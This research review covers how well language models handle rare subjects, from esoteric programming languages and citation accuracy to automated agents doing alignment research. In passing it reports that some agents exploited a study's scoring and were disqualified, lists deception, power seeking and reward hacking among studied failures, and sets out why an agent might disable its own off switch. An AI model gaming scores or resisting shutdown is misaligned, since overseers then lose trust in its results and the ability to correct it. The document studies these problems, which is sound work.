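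GPT-5.4 solved no Whitespace problems when prompted, but as an agent it solved all 80 and missed one of the 320 problems across the four languages. Both studies used the same model, so the improvement came from what it could do during the task rather than from further training on the languages.

The agents also differed much more than they do in common languages. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixes to real Python projects, all six scored between 73 and 80 percent. The researchers repeated every run twice, and no score changed by more than 2 problems out of 80. The agents ran in different companies' software, but the two strongest solved only one or two fewer problems per language when switched to the software that Kimi K2.5 used.

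### A route through a common language

The strongest agents wrote little Brainfuck by hand. Brainfuck has no variables, only a tape of cells that each hold a number from 0 to 255, so the programmer has to keep track of what each cell contains and which one the program is pointing to. It reads numbers one character at a time, so a program that adds 27 and 15 must read the digits, carry the 1 and print the result digit by digit.

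Claude Opus 4.6 solved the first three problems by writing Brainfuck directly. For the fourth, adding two integers, it wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program that failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code. The Python program named the cells, tracked the pointer, and had functions for copying cells and doing arithmetic on decimal digits. The generated code was 24,500 bytes long and passed all six tests. Opus 4.6 reused the Python functions on later problems. GPT-5.4 built a generator with much the same structure, although neither agent's instructions suggested this.

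Writing a generator turns most of a Brainfuck problem into a Python problem. The agent still has to get a few small pieces of Brainfuck right, such as the code for copying a cell, but it can test each piece once and then combine them in a language it knows very well. Other common languages can also work. With Python generators, Opus 4.6 solved 64 of the 80 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 solved 79. With JavaScript, they solved 63 and 77, and with Rust, 55 and 79.

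When Sharma and colleagues forbade generators, Opus 4.6 solved only 27 of the Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 solved 29. Scores on Befunge-98 also fell sharply. The researchers enforced the rule by removing the agents' command-line access, so scores may have fallen partly because the agents could no longer use the command line for other things, such as automatic testing. GPT-5.4 still solved far more Brainfuck problems than the 5 it had solved with its best prompting method, which suggests that tools helped in ways besides generators.

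The researchers' online summary adds that the ban had little effect on Whitespace and Shakespeare, which it says the agents could already solve without generators. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that Opus 4.6 wrote an 84-line translator for Whitespace before attempting the first problem. It is therefore unclear how much working through another language mattered for Whitespace.

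### Advice, code and feedback

The weaker agents were also free to write generators, but this had not helped them, and the researchers tried to find out why. They first gave three of these agents written advice, drawn from Opus 4.6's work, to write a generator, build and test reusable parts, and fix errors in the generator rather than in its output. They then added a small code library with functions for assigning cells, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers, and a simulator for Befunge-98. The library contained no solutions to the problems. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

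| Agent and language | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Knowing about the method was not enough for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, because they couldn't reliably write its difficult parts. They could use it once they were given a library of those parts, and Sonnet 4.6 then did as well on Brainfuck as Opus 4.6 had done alone. A strong model or a human expert could therefore help weaker models with a rare subject by building the right tools once. But Haiku 4.5 still failed at nearly everything with the same library, so this doesn't work for every model.

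More feedback also helped only some agents. When Sharma and colleagues varied the number of times an agent could run its code on each problem, from three to unlimited, Opus 4.6 did better with more runs in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98. Sonnet 4.6 improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku 4.5 stayed close to zero however many runs it had. Opus 4.6 also solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many output tokens as Sonnet 4.6, because it found a reusable method early and needed fewer tokens for later problems.

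Skills seem to carry over best when a strong model has both fast feedback and a route through familiar material. Despite being a strong model, GPT-5.4 solved almost nothing when researchers only prompted it. Opus 4.6 lost more than half its Brainfuck score when it could not work through Python. Haiku 4.5 had both an interpreter and a ready-made library, but was too weak to benefit from them.

Programming is an especially favorable case for carrying skills over, because an agent can run a program and see within seconds what it does, and each of these problems has a definite right answer. Many research questions have neither quick feedback nor a definite answer, so success in Brainfuck is limited evidence about how well agents would do alignment research.

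### Rare, or hard by design?

Esoteric languages are difficult as well as rare. Sharma and Chopra say the languages' deliberately exotic syntax is a more important source of difficulty than the lack of training data. Models' perfect scores in Python show that the problems are easy, but not that Brainfuck would be easy if it were as common as Python. People who program well in Python would also find Brainfuck slow and error-prone.

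Sharma and Chopra reply that models have solved olympiad problems and open questions in mathematics, so difficulty alone does not explain scores of a few percent. This reply is weak, because solving hard problems in a familiar notation is little evidence that a model can solve easy ones in a notation as awkward as Brainfuck's. Sharma and Chopra accept that they have not proved that scarcity is the cause. They suggest an experiment with an invented language, keeping its complexity fixed and varying only how much of it appears in the training data.

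The agents' scores suggest that a language's design matters a lot. Brainfuck is the most common of the four languages, with 16 times as many repositories as Whitespace, but no agent did better in Brainfuck than in Whitespace. Whitespace is written in invisible characters, but it is otherwise a fairly conventional language with numbers, labels and jumps. Once an agent has a script that produces the characters, the rest resembles ordinary low-level programming. Four languages are too few to estimate a trend, but among these the rarer language was often easier for agents with tools.

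Languages that are rare but ordinary in design provide better evidence about scarcity. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) tested models on Gleam and MoonBit, two recent general-purpose languages much like mainstream ones. They translated 227 hard problems into nine languages and gave them to four models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, without examples or tools.

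| Languages | GitHub repositories | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Python, Java | 18.7 to 21.5 million | 59–89% |
| R, Lua, Haskell, Julia, Racket | 22,200 to 981,000 | 27–84% |
| Gleam, MoonBit | 2,900 and 400 | 0–1% |

Gleam has about 7,400 times fewer repositories than Python and MoonBit about 54,000 times fewer, which is within the range of the esoteric languages. Strange design is unlikely to explain their near-zero scores, so lack of exposure alone can apparently stop a model from writing correct programs. Translation errors are also an unlikely cause, at least for Gleam, because its creator checked 50 of the translated problems and found no major errors.

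Models did surprisingly well in the middle group of languages. Racket has almost a thousand times fewer repositories than Python, but every model solved at least 27 percent of the problems in it. Gleam has about eight times fewer than Racket, and scores there were close to zero. This looks more like a threshold than a steady decline, although the comparison exaggerates how sudden the drop is. The training data of GPT-4o and o3-mini ended in October 2023, and even by March 2024 Gleam had only 560 repositories and MoonBit had 7. Both languages have also changed since then, so a model that saw some early code might have learned outdated rules.

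A model's skill can differ between two programming languages for reasons other than how often each appears in its training data. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4o mini solved 48 percent of a set of problems in Python but no more than about 15 percent in Java, JavaScript, C++, C# or PHP, which are all very common languages too. They had adapted the problems from a test designed for Python, which may have made the versions in other languages harder.

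Giagnorio and colleagues also tried to teach models the new languages. Further pretraining on public code, from 2,159 Gleam repositories and 262 MoonBit ones, worked better than putting examples or documentation in the prompt, and raised scores on the hard problems to about 15 percent. But further pretraining can damage a model's ability to follow instructions. The researchers therefore trained the base version of a model on the new language and then added the difference between the parameters of its instruction-following and base versions:

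final model = base model trained on the new language + (instruction-following model − base model)

This raised scores to more than 25 percent, close to the lowest scores in the middle group. None of these methods let a model compile its code and read the errors, so the results don't show how well an agent with tools could do in a language that is rare but otherwise ordinary.

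## How well do models know small research literatures such as alignment?

When models answer from memory, they make more mistakes about little-cited papers, recent papers and some fields. Alignment research is young and has a small literature, so one would expect models to know it less well than machine learning in general. No published study appears to have tested this, but most alignment papers share their methods and vocabulary with machine learning, one of the fields in which models do best.

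### Asking a model for references

Researchers usually test how well a model knows a literature by asking it for references. A reference is easy to check, because anyone can look up whether a paper with that title and those authors exists. The paper's citation count can also serve as a proxy for how often it is mentioned in the training data, since each citation repeats the title and authors in another document.

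Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science and looked up all 100 on Google Scholar. Nineteen did not exist, and for most of the other 81, GPT-4.1 got details such as the authors or the journal wrong. Only 17 of the 100 references were completely correct, a figure calculated from the average scores that Niimi reports.

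For the 81 real papers, Niimi measured how similar each reference was to the true one, on a scale where 1 means the two match. Similarity correlated with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (0.75) and leveled off close to 1 at about 1,000 citations. Niimi concludes that GPT-4.1 had memorized papers above that point almost word for word.

The correlation covers only papers that exist, so it measures how accurately GPT-4.1 recalls a paper's details, not how often it invents one. A second comparison, between references above and below the median of 818 citations, is less convincing. The more cited half scored 1.25 out of 2 on average and the less cited half 0.73, but this comparison seems to include the 19 invented papers, which have no citations and score zero by definition. If all 19 were in the lower half, the real papers there averaged about 1.16, and most of the gap disappears.

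GPT-4.1 did well on two methods for processing images but poorly on two techniques for language models, retrieval-augmented generation (giving a model documents to consult) and LoRA (a way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources). Niimi suggests that the training data contained less about the weaker topics. Both techniques are widely used, though, so how new they are may matter more than how much has been written about them. With only five references per topic, some of the differences are probably due to chance.

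Models also recall more coauthors for well-known researchers. *Remembering Unequally* (Kalhor and Mashhadi, 2025) tested whether three models could name the coauthors of 1,596 researchers in ten disciplines, half of them highly cited and half much less so. DeepSeek R1 named 21 percent of the coauthors listed on Google Scholar for the highly cited researchers and 9 percent for the others. Surnames counted as a match if they were 60 percent similar, which is a loose standard because unrelated surnames are often about 50 percent similar. The gap remained when the threshold was raised to 90 percent, though the figures fell to 11 and 3 percent.

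For DeepSeek R1, the gap was statistically significant in every discipline except clinical medicine. That exception may not mean much, because it disappeared when the researchers took their coauthor lists from OpenAlex, a larger database, instead of Google Scholar.

### Differences between fields

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) compared how often models fabricate references in four broad fields. Ten models produced 69,557 references on about 100 topics, and a program searched for each reference in three scholarly databases. The program scored each one from 0 to 100 on how well its title, authors and year matched a real paper, and any reference scoring below 80 counted as fabricated.

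| Field | References counted as fabricated |
|---|---|
| Language processing and AI | 26.6% |
| Biomedical research | 39.4% |
| Climate and environmental science | 41.8% |
| Structural engineering | 50.1% |

"Fabricated" is too strong a word for many of these references. More than half (58.3 percent) scored between 65 and 79. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references in that range, and it found that 71 were real. Only 6 percent of the references counted as fabricated bore no resemblance to any paper in the databases. Accepting scores of 65 or more lowers the overall fabrication rate from about 42 percent to about 17 percent. Naser does not give each field's rate under this looser rule, so it is unclear how much of the difference between fields would remain. One of the three databases is especially strong in computer science and biomedicine, so real engineering papers may have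 been harder to confirm.

Naser's explanation is that models make fewer mistakes in fields with more text in their training data. This is a plausible interpretation of the ranking, but the audit did not measure it. The ranking also has little to do with the size of the literatures. Structural engineering is an old and large field, but according to Naser its research appears mainly in subscription journals, which leave fewer traces on the open web. Depending on the model, 77 to 92 percent of the confirmed references were to papers that are free to read, compared with roughly half of all published research. This is good news for alignment research, which appears mostly in open conference proceedings, preprints and forum posts.

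Comparing topics within one discipline removes some of these differences, because the journals and databases are much the same. Naser cites an experiment on mental health in which GPT-4o fabricated 6 percent of its references on major depression and 28 to 29 percent on less widely known conditions, such as body dysmorphic disorder. This is closer to the situation of a small specialty within a large field, although depression differs from the other conditions in more than the amount written about it.

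In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 fields within computer science. They checked about 332,000 of the references by title and found that about half were invalid. The invalid share, averaged across models, ranged from 28.8 percent in computation and language, which covers most research on language models, to 80.2 percent in digital libraries. In both studies, models did best in language processing among the fields compared.

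Some of the differences in this study come from the prompts. All of Grok 4's references in artificial intelligence were invalid, and Xu and colleagues found that it had mostly pieced the titles together from the example papers in the prompt. Asking for a fixed number of references probably also pushes a model to invent some. Naser instructed the models in an audit to list at least eight papers, but only ones they were confident existed. GPT-5-mini gave about half as many references as most other models, and 11.4 percent of them counted as fabricated. Xu and colleagues found that 50.9 percent of the larger GPT-5's references were invalid. The two studies covered different fields, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a smaller model would not normally do so much better.

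Asking for a fixed number of papers is a particular problem in small fields. A model that knows only the ten best-known papers on a narrow topic will look reliable when asked for ten and unreliable when asked for thirty.

### Recent papers

Models do much worse on recent papers. Xu and colleagues found that 27.6 percent of the references dated 2000 were invalid, and that the share rose steadily to 98.8 percent for those dated 2025. Naser asked for either the most influential papers on a topic or the most significant advances since 2020, and counted 55.0 percent of the references as fabricated in the first case and 74.1 percent in the second. All ten models did worse on recent work. (Both figures are higher than the rates for whole fields, probably because those rates include prompts in which the models chose from a list of papers.)

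One reason is that a model can't know a paper that came out after its developers collected the training data, and most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Even a paper in the training data may have been too new for many others to have cited it. The results by year can also exaggerate the problem, because the year is whatever the model wrote in the reference. If models tend to give invented papers recent dates, the share of invalid references will be high for recent years even if the models know the real papers from those years fairly well.

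Recency matters a great deal for alignment. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how safety research deals with racism, counted 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Of these, 1,862 (85 percent) appeared in 2024 or 2025, compared with 50 percent of all papers at the same conferences. Even if a model knew safety papers as well as other papers of the same age, it would know a smaller share of them overall, because more of them are recent.

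This disadvantage should shrink for any given paper as later papers cite it and developers train new models, but it may persist for the field as a whole while the number of papers is growing so fast. At three of the largest machine learning conferences, 43 percent of the safety papers since 2019 appeared in 2026, even though the count excludes the last of that year's three conferences.

### Mixed evidence

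Other comparisons between fields found smaller or less consistent differences. In *SurveyGen*, Bao, Nayeem and colleagues (2025) had six models write literature surveys and compared them with 120 published ones in biology, medicine, psychology and computer science. No model's scores differed significantly between disciplines for similarity of content to the human survey or for the share of the human survey's key points covered. Scores for overlap in wording and similarity of structure did differ, and the wording scores were generally higher in computer science and psychology.

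These results are weak evidence of what models remember, because the researchers' system found relevant papers and gave the models their abstracts. When the models wrote surveys without that help, at most 36 percent of their references were real, but Bao and colleagues do not break this figure down by discipline. There were also only 30 surveys per discipline, a small sample for detecting a moderate difference, and none of the four disciplines is small. The study fits the earlier finding that models do nearly as well on rare subjects as on common ones when given the right page to read.

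In *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) tested models' knowledge of linguistics. They turned a database of 192 features of the world's languages into multiple-choice questions, such as how large a language's set of consonants is. They then estimated how much web content there is about each area of linguistics by counting Google results for the names of its features. GPT-4o's accuracy in an area had a correlation of 0.72 with the logarithm of the number of results, compared with 0.57 for Google's Gemma 3 and only 0.05 for Llama 3.3.

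The researchers suggest that Llama's developers may have selected their training data differently. Chance is another possible explanation. With only nine areas, a correlation must be above about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and only GPT-4o's is. Google's counts are also rough, and some areas may simply have harder questions.

The same study has better evidence about individual languages. Arčon and colleagues took a sample of 100 languages that the database covers well and compared the models' accuracy on each language with its rating on a six-level scale of available digital text and data. The rank correlation was 0.73 for GPT-4o, 0.71 for Llama and 0.60 for Gemma, although Llama showed no pattern across areas of linguistics. GPT-4o answered 70 percent of the questions about English correctly and 25 percent of those about Maricopa, a Native American language.

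General tests of academic knowledge are of limited help here. *SuperGPQA* (2025) has 26,529 questions across 285 graduate-level disciplines, with at least 50 in each. It covers so many disciplines because earlier tests concentrated on common subjects such as mathematics and law. But its developers removed questions that were easy for models, so, as with AA-Omniscience, a low score in one discipline may reflect only the choice of questions.

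None of these studies measured training data. Niimi, and Kalhor and Mashhadi, used citations as a proxy for exposure, while Arčon and colleagues used search results and the amount of digital text in a language. Naser, and Xu and colleagues, compared fields and years and offered training data as the likely explanation. Bao and colleagues did not try to estimate exposure. The evidence that exposure causes differences between whole fields is therefore much weaker than the evidence for single facts. For single facts, Kandpal and colleagues counted documents in the training text and removed some of them.

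The models are also old or small by the standards of late 2026, and Naser deliberately left out the largest ones. In the strongest models, differences between fields may now be small, except for very small topics and very recent papers. The differences were small for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the study by Smith and colleagues.

### How large is the alignment literature?

Estimates of the size of the alignment literature range from a few hundred papers to tens of thousands, mainly because researchers disagree about what to count. Most estimates cover "AI safety", which is usually broader than alignment.

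The largest estimates come from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 AI safety articles were published from 2018 to 2023, about 2 percent of all AI research. ETO's *AI safety* page has more recent data, for 2019 to 2024. It lists 11,829 articles with American authors, which is 21 percent of the total and implies roughly 56,000 articles overall.

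ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that these figures cover all research on making AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects. The topics include alignment with human values, but also bias, explainability (making a model's decisions understandable) and robustness to unusual or noisy data. A paper on whether a self-driving car can recognize road signs in the rain could count. ETO trained a classifier to find such papers and warns that the classifier sometimes includes papers that don't belong.

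Silva's much narrower definition covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Language models sorted 69,290 conference papers by title and abstract, and 2,182 (3.1 percent) met the definition. The annual number rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent).

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applied a similar method to the three largest machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It counted 2,328 safety papers among 55,794 from 2019 to 2026. The share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019, when there were nine safety papers, to 8.3 percent in 2026.

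Even these counts include a lot of work that some researchers would not call alignment. The largest topic in Silva's count is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, with 761 papers. Red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, has 422. Six topics are closest to alignment in the strict sense:

- training models to behave as intended (398 papers)
- overseeing systems that are too capable for people to check unaided (113)
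- agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems (37)
- scheming and deception by AI systems (14)
- models that researchers give a flaw on purpose in order to study it (3)
- control, which aims to prevent harm even from a misaligned system (2)

Together they have 567 papers. Interpretability arguably belongs on the list too, since one of its aims is to check what a model is really doing. Adding it would more than double the total.

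| What counts | Where and when | Papers | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, very broadly defined | All AI research in English, 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |
| Safety of highly capable AI | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Safety of highly capable AI | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| The six topics closest to alignment | The same ten conferences | 567 | 0.8% |
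| Agent foundations only | The same ten conferences | 37 | 0.05% |

The narrower definition of safety gives a larger share than the broad one because the conference figures are shares of the papers at a few leading conferences, while ETO's figure is a share of more than two million articles on every kind of AI research. The share is higher still in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which compared academic and corporate research on generative AI and counted 693 papers on safety and reliability out of 4,412 on generative AI, or about 16 percent. A statement such as "safety is 2 percent of AI research" therefore means little without the definition of safety and the set of papers used.

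Definitions also change what the literature seems to be about. Much of the literature reviewed in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) is about safe reinforcement learning, such as how a robot can explore without damaging anything. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) called value alignment the field's most important long-term topic but also included explainability. The studies agree that the literature began to grow quickly in about 2015 or 2016.

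Conference counts also leave out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety work, according to the forum post. This affects some topics more than others. The post lists only nine conference papers on control and five on models with deliberate flaws, but a model's training data may include far more about both from websites. Sorting papers by topic is also imprecise. The post lists 34 papers on scheming and deception, while Silva found 14 at a larger set of conferences. The post's data covers two extra years (2019 and 2026), but they may not explain all of the difference.

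A model's knowledge of a field depends more on the amount of training text about it than on the number of papers, and nobody appears to have measured alignment's share of any training corpus. Citation counts roughly indicate how often other documents mention a paper. By ETO's broad definition, the average safety article has 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. The average safety paper may therefore be mentioned more often in training text than the average AI paper, which would partly offset the field's small size. But 28 is far below the roughly 1,000 citations at which GPT-4.1 gave almost perfect references, and a few famous papers probably raise the average well above what is typical.

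The formula that Smith and colleagues fitted to 16 open models gives a sense of how much the definition matters. For a model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, it predicts these scores for the quality of references, where 1 is the best possible:

| Works on the topic | Predicted quality |
|---|---|
| 45,000 | 0.84 |
| 2,182 | 0.75 |
| 567 | 0.69 |
| 37 | 0.57 |

By this formula, the model would score 15 points lower out of 100 on a field about 80 times smaller, a noticeable but moderate drop. This estimate may well be too high for this particular model, whose actual scores hardly varied with the size of the topic. The inputs are also too low, because Smith and colleagues counted works in OpenAlex, which includes much more than conference papers.

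### What alignment shares with machine learning

Most of the safety papers that researchers have counted are also machine learning papers, an overlap that a paper count alone does not show. Silva found 97.1 percent of them at conferences on machine learning and language processing, and only 63 at the three ethics conferences. Of the papers, 93.8 percent relied on automated metrics, such as benchmark scores, 37.6 percent analyzed the inside of a model, and only about 1 percent used studies with people.

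Safety research also shares authors with the rest of machine learning. According to the forum post, only about 600 of 2,300 safety papers had a confirmed link to one of the safety organizations, training programs or funders on its list. The true number is higher, because the search covered only each paper's first page and acknowledgments. But the linked share has fallen from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026, so most of the recent growth has come from researchers outside those organizations, who presumably write much like others in machine learning.

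One typical kind of empirical alignment paper proposes a new method for training a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers take an open model, collect pairs of answers, change the formula that sets how strongly the model is trained to prefer the better one, and compare the result with existing methods on benchmarks. The developers of Olmo 3 used the same kind of training simply to make their models more useful. A language model helping with such a paper would need to know the same programming libraries, statistics and technical terms as for a paper on capabilities. Only the particular question and a limited number of earlier papers would be rare in its training data.

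Conceptual alignment research has less in common with machine learning. One well-known problem is how to design an agent that lets people switch it off. Suppose the agent always takes the action with the highest expected value by its own goals. Let V_on be the value it expects if it keeps running and V_off the value it expects if someone switches it off.

- If V_on > V_off, the agent has a reason to disable the switch.
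- If V_off > V_on, it has a reason to press the switch itself.

One proposed solution is to add a correction to the agent's goals so that the two values are equal in every situation. The agent then has no reason to interfere, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working.

Work on this problem involves definitions, proofs and counterexamples, and there may be no model to train or benchmark to run, so most machine learning papers are of little help. But the work also borrows from decision theory and economics, which have large literatures. A language model would therefore know many of the basic tools, but it is less likely to know which solutions people have already proposed and why they fail.

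This part of the field is also the hardest to count. ETO's definition excludes research agendas and tends to exclude papers that mainly reframe a problem or raise questions for future research, as much conceptual work does. The conference counts include only a few dozen papers on agent foundations and leave out the forums where much of the discussion takes place. The low numbers reflect where people publish as well as how much they write, so they are a poor guide to what a model was trained on.

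Part of Naser's audit comes closest to directly testing models' knowledge of alignment. Its 25 topics in language processing and AI include alignment techniques for large language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgments of its answers) and safety benchmarks. Naser gives a single rate for all 25 topics, but the references are public, so other researchers could calculate the rates for these three and compare them with the rate for, say, machine translation. All three are empirical topics, however, where alignment overlaps most with machine learning. The audit has no topic in conceptual alignment research, so it can't show whether models know that literature less well.

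## How well do AI agents perform alignment research?

AI agents outperformed experienced researchers in two 2026 studies of alignment problems that a computer can score. The agents had many more chances to test their ideas than the researchers did, and they worked mostly with published techniques. It is still unknown whether agents are worse at alignment research than at capabilities research, because no published study appears to have compared the two on matched tasks.

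### Training a model with a weaker teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. If the strong model copies the weaker model's mistakes, it will end up no better than the weaker model. But the strong model may have learned much of what it needs during pretraining, so a good method could bring out that ability despite the bad labels.

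The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The researchers scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" is the student's performance after training with the teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is its performance after training with correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent, a method that brings the student to 75 percent recovers 15 of the 20 points between them, for a score of 0.75.

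Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, such as training only on the labels the teacher was confident about. Their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days. Each could train models in its own workspace and send predictions to a server for scoring, and the agents shared their findings and code. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as looking inside the student model or giving some training examples more weight. After about 800 hours of combined work, the agents' best method scored 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

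This comparison favors the agents. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so the best score partly reflects repeated attempts at the same test. Some agents exploited the scoring in other ways, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

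New tasks are a better test of whether a method works. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 at judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 at judging computer code. The coding score was still about twice that of the human-tuned methods. Another of the agents' leading methods scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at judging code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the student's guesses from before training, which were much poorer for code.

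The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. Performance improved by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. They suspect that their way of reading the model's initial opinions was too simple. They also tested only one method, which Anthropic describes as the agents' most effective. But Wen and colleagues identify it as one that scored 0.78 on the original task, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested at this scale.

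The method that scored 0.78 estimates how often the teacher mislabels different kinds of examples. It uses these error rates and Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's labels with the student's initial predictions. It then trains the student on the resulting probabilities and repeats these steps with the improved student. Statisticians have long used this approach, called expectation-maximization, for data with hidden values. Another method, which scored 0.93, looks for a direction in the student's internal representations that separates good answers from bad ones. It then tries random changes to the student's parameters and shifts the parameters towards those that make the student's choices more consistent when the two answers swap places.

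The literature on weak-to-strong generalization is young, since the original paper dates from 2023. But most of the tools these methods use come from statistics and general machine learning, which have very large literatures. The agents could make progress on a rare problem with common skills, much as the strongest coding agents solved Brainfuck problems by way of Python.

Without different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, although their best score was still almost three times the human score. Agents that had to follow a fixed workflow did worse than agents that could choose their own, because they rushed into full experiments without first testing their ideas on a small scale.

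Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because it is unusually easy to automate. A single number measures success, which is not true of most alignment problems.

### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tried agents on a wider range of problems. They chose ten kinds of bad behavior that public benchmarks already measure:

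- sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief)
- jailbreaks (complying with harmful requests in disguise)
- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success)
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, the agents tried to improve a small open model, with between 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, on three to five benchmarks. The researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score a method closed:

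share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root. A method that closed 50, 50 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks would score 29 percent, while the ordinary average would be 37 percent. A method that failed to improve performance on one of the benchmarks would score zero.

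Each run began with a literature review. Four agents searched the web for earlier work and summarized each relevant method in enough detail for another agent to reproduce it. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the review and the latest results, choose a method, and describe it in a short paper. After an automatic check of the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. The rules prohibited training on benchmark questions and copying answers from a stronger model.

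The agents improved the models on all ten failures, closing between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic. The top method also beat the original model on all ten tests that the researchers had hidden from the agents, one for each failure. The researchers then used Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior in another, and found that the agents' methods made the models safer in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had trained.

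These further tests were necessary because agents can easily find a method that works on only one benchmark. When a team worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap. The same method closed only 2 percent of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark, and on a third it made the model worse, widening the gap by 11.9 percent.

The winning methods also lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. General knowledge and mathematics scores mostly held steady. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's performance in any of these three areas, but their tests were small, and a drop usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to count as clear.

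Larger models were harder to improve without making them less helpful. The researchers gave teams of 12 agents a week to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behavior at once in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. The best accepted methods scored about 22 out of 100 on the smaller model and 39 on the larger one. A score of 20 could mean closing a fifth of the gap for all ten behaviors. One method for the smaller model scored 48, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

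### Agents against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

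The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. On three of them, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20 percent.

The human researchers could not test their ideas or revise them after seeing a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the paper, Chen and colleagues call these ideas "one-shot". The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The deception figures exaggerate the difference further because they compare the agents' best attempts with the average human idea. The agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human idea.

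The agents' advantage seems to have come largely from trial and error. They took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea, and 8.6 hours on the four failures where a human idea had passed the checks and scored above zero. A person who could run experiments for a day or two might also have improved a lot. That would have been expensive, though, since the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use.

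The agents did about equally well whether or not they started from a human idea. The researchers ran 30 teams that each began with one of the human ideas and 30 that chose their own direction. The result suggests only that one more untested idea from an expert added little to what the agents could already find. They may still have benefited from human research, because both groups began by reading the same kind of literature review, which consisted mostly of human work.

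In another test, on jailbreaks, the researchers gave each of five agents a different human idea. These teams tried a wider range of methods at first, but the difference disappeared after about 20 attempts, and they did no better than teams without human ideas. In the April study, different starting points had helped a lot. The two studies used different problems and models, and it is unclear which of these explains the conflicting results.

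### An early version of Claude Opus 4.8

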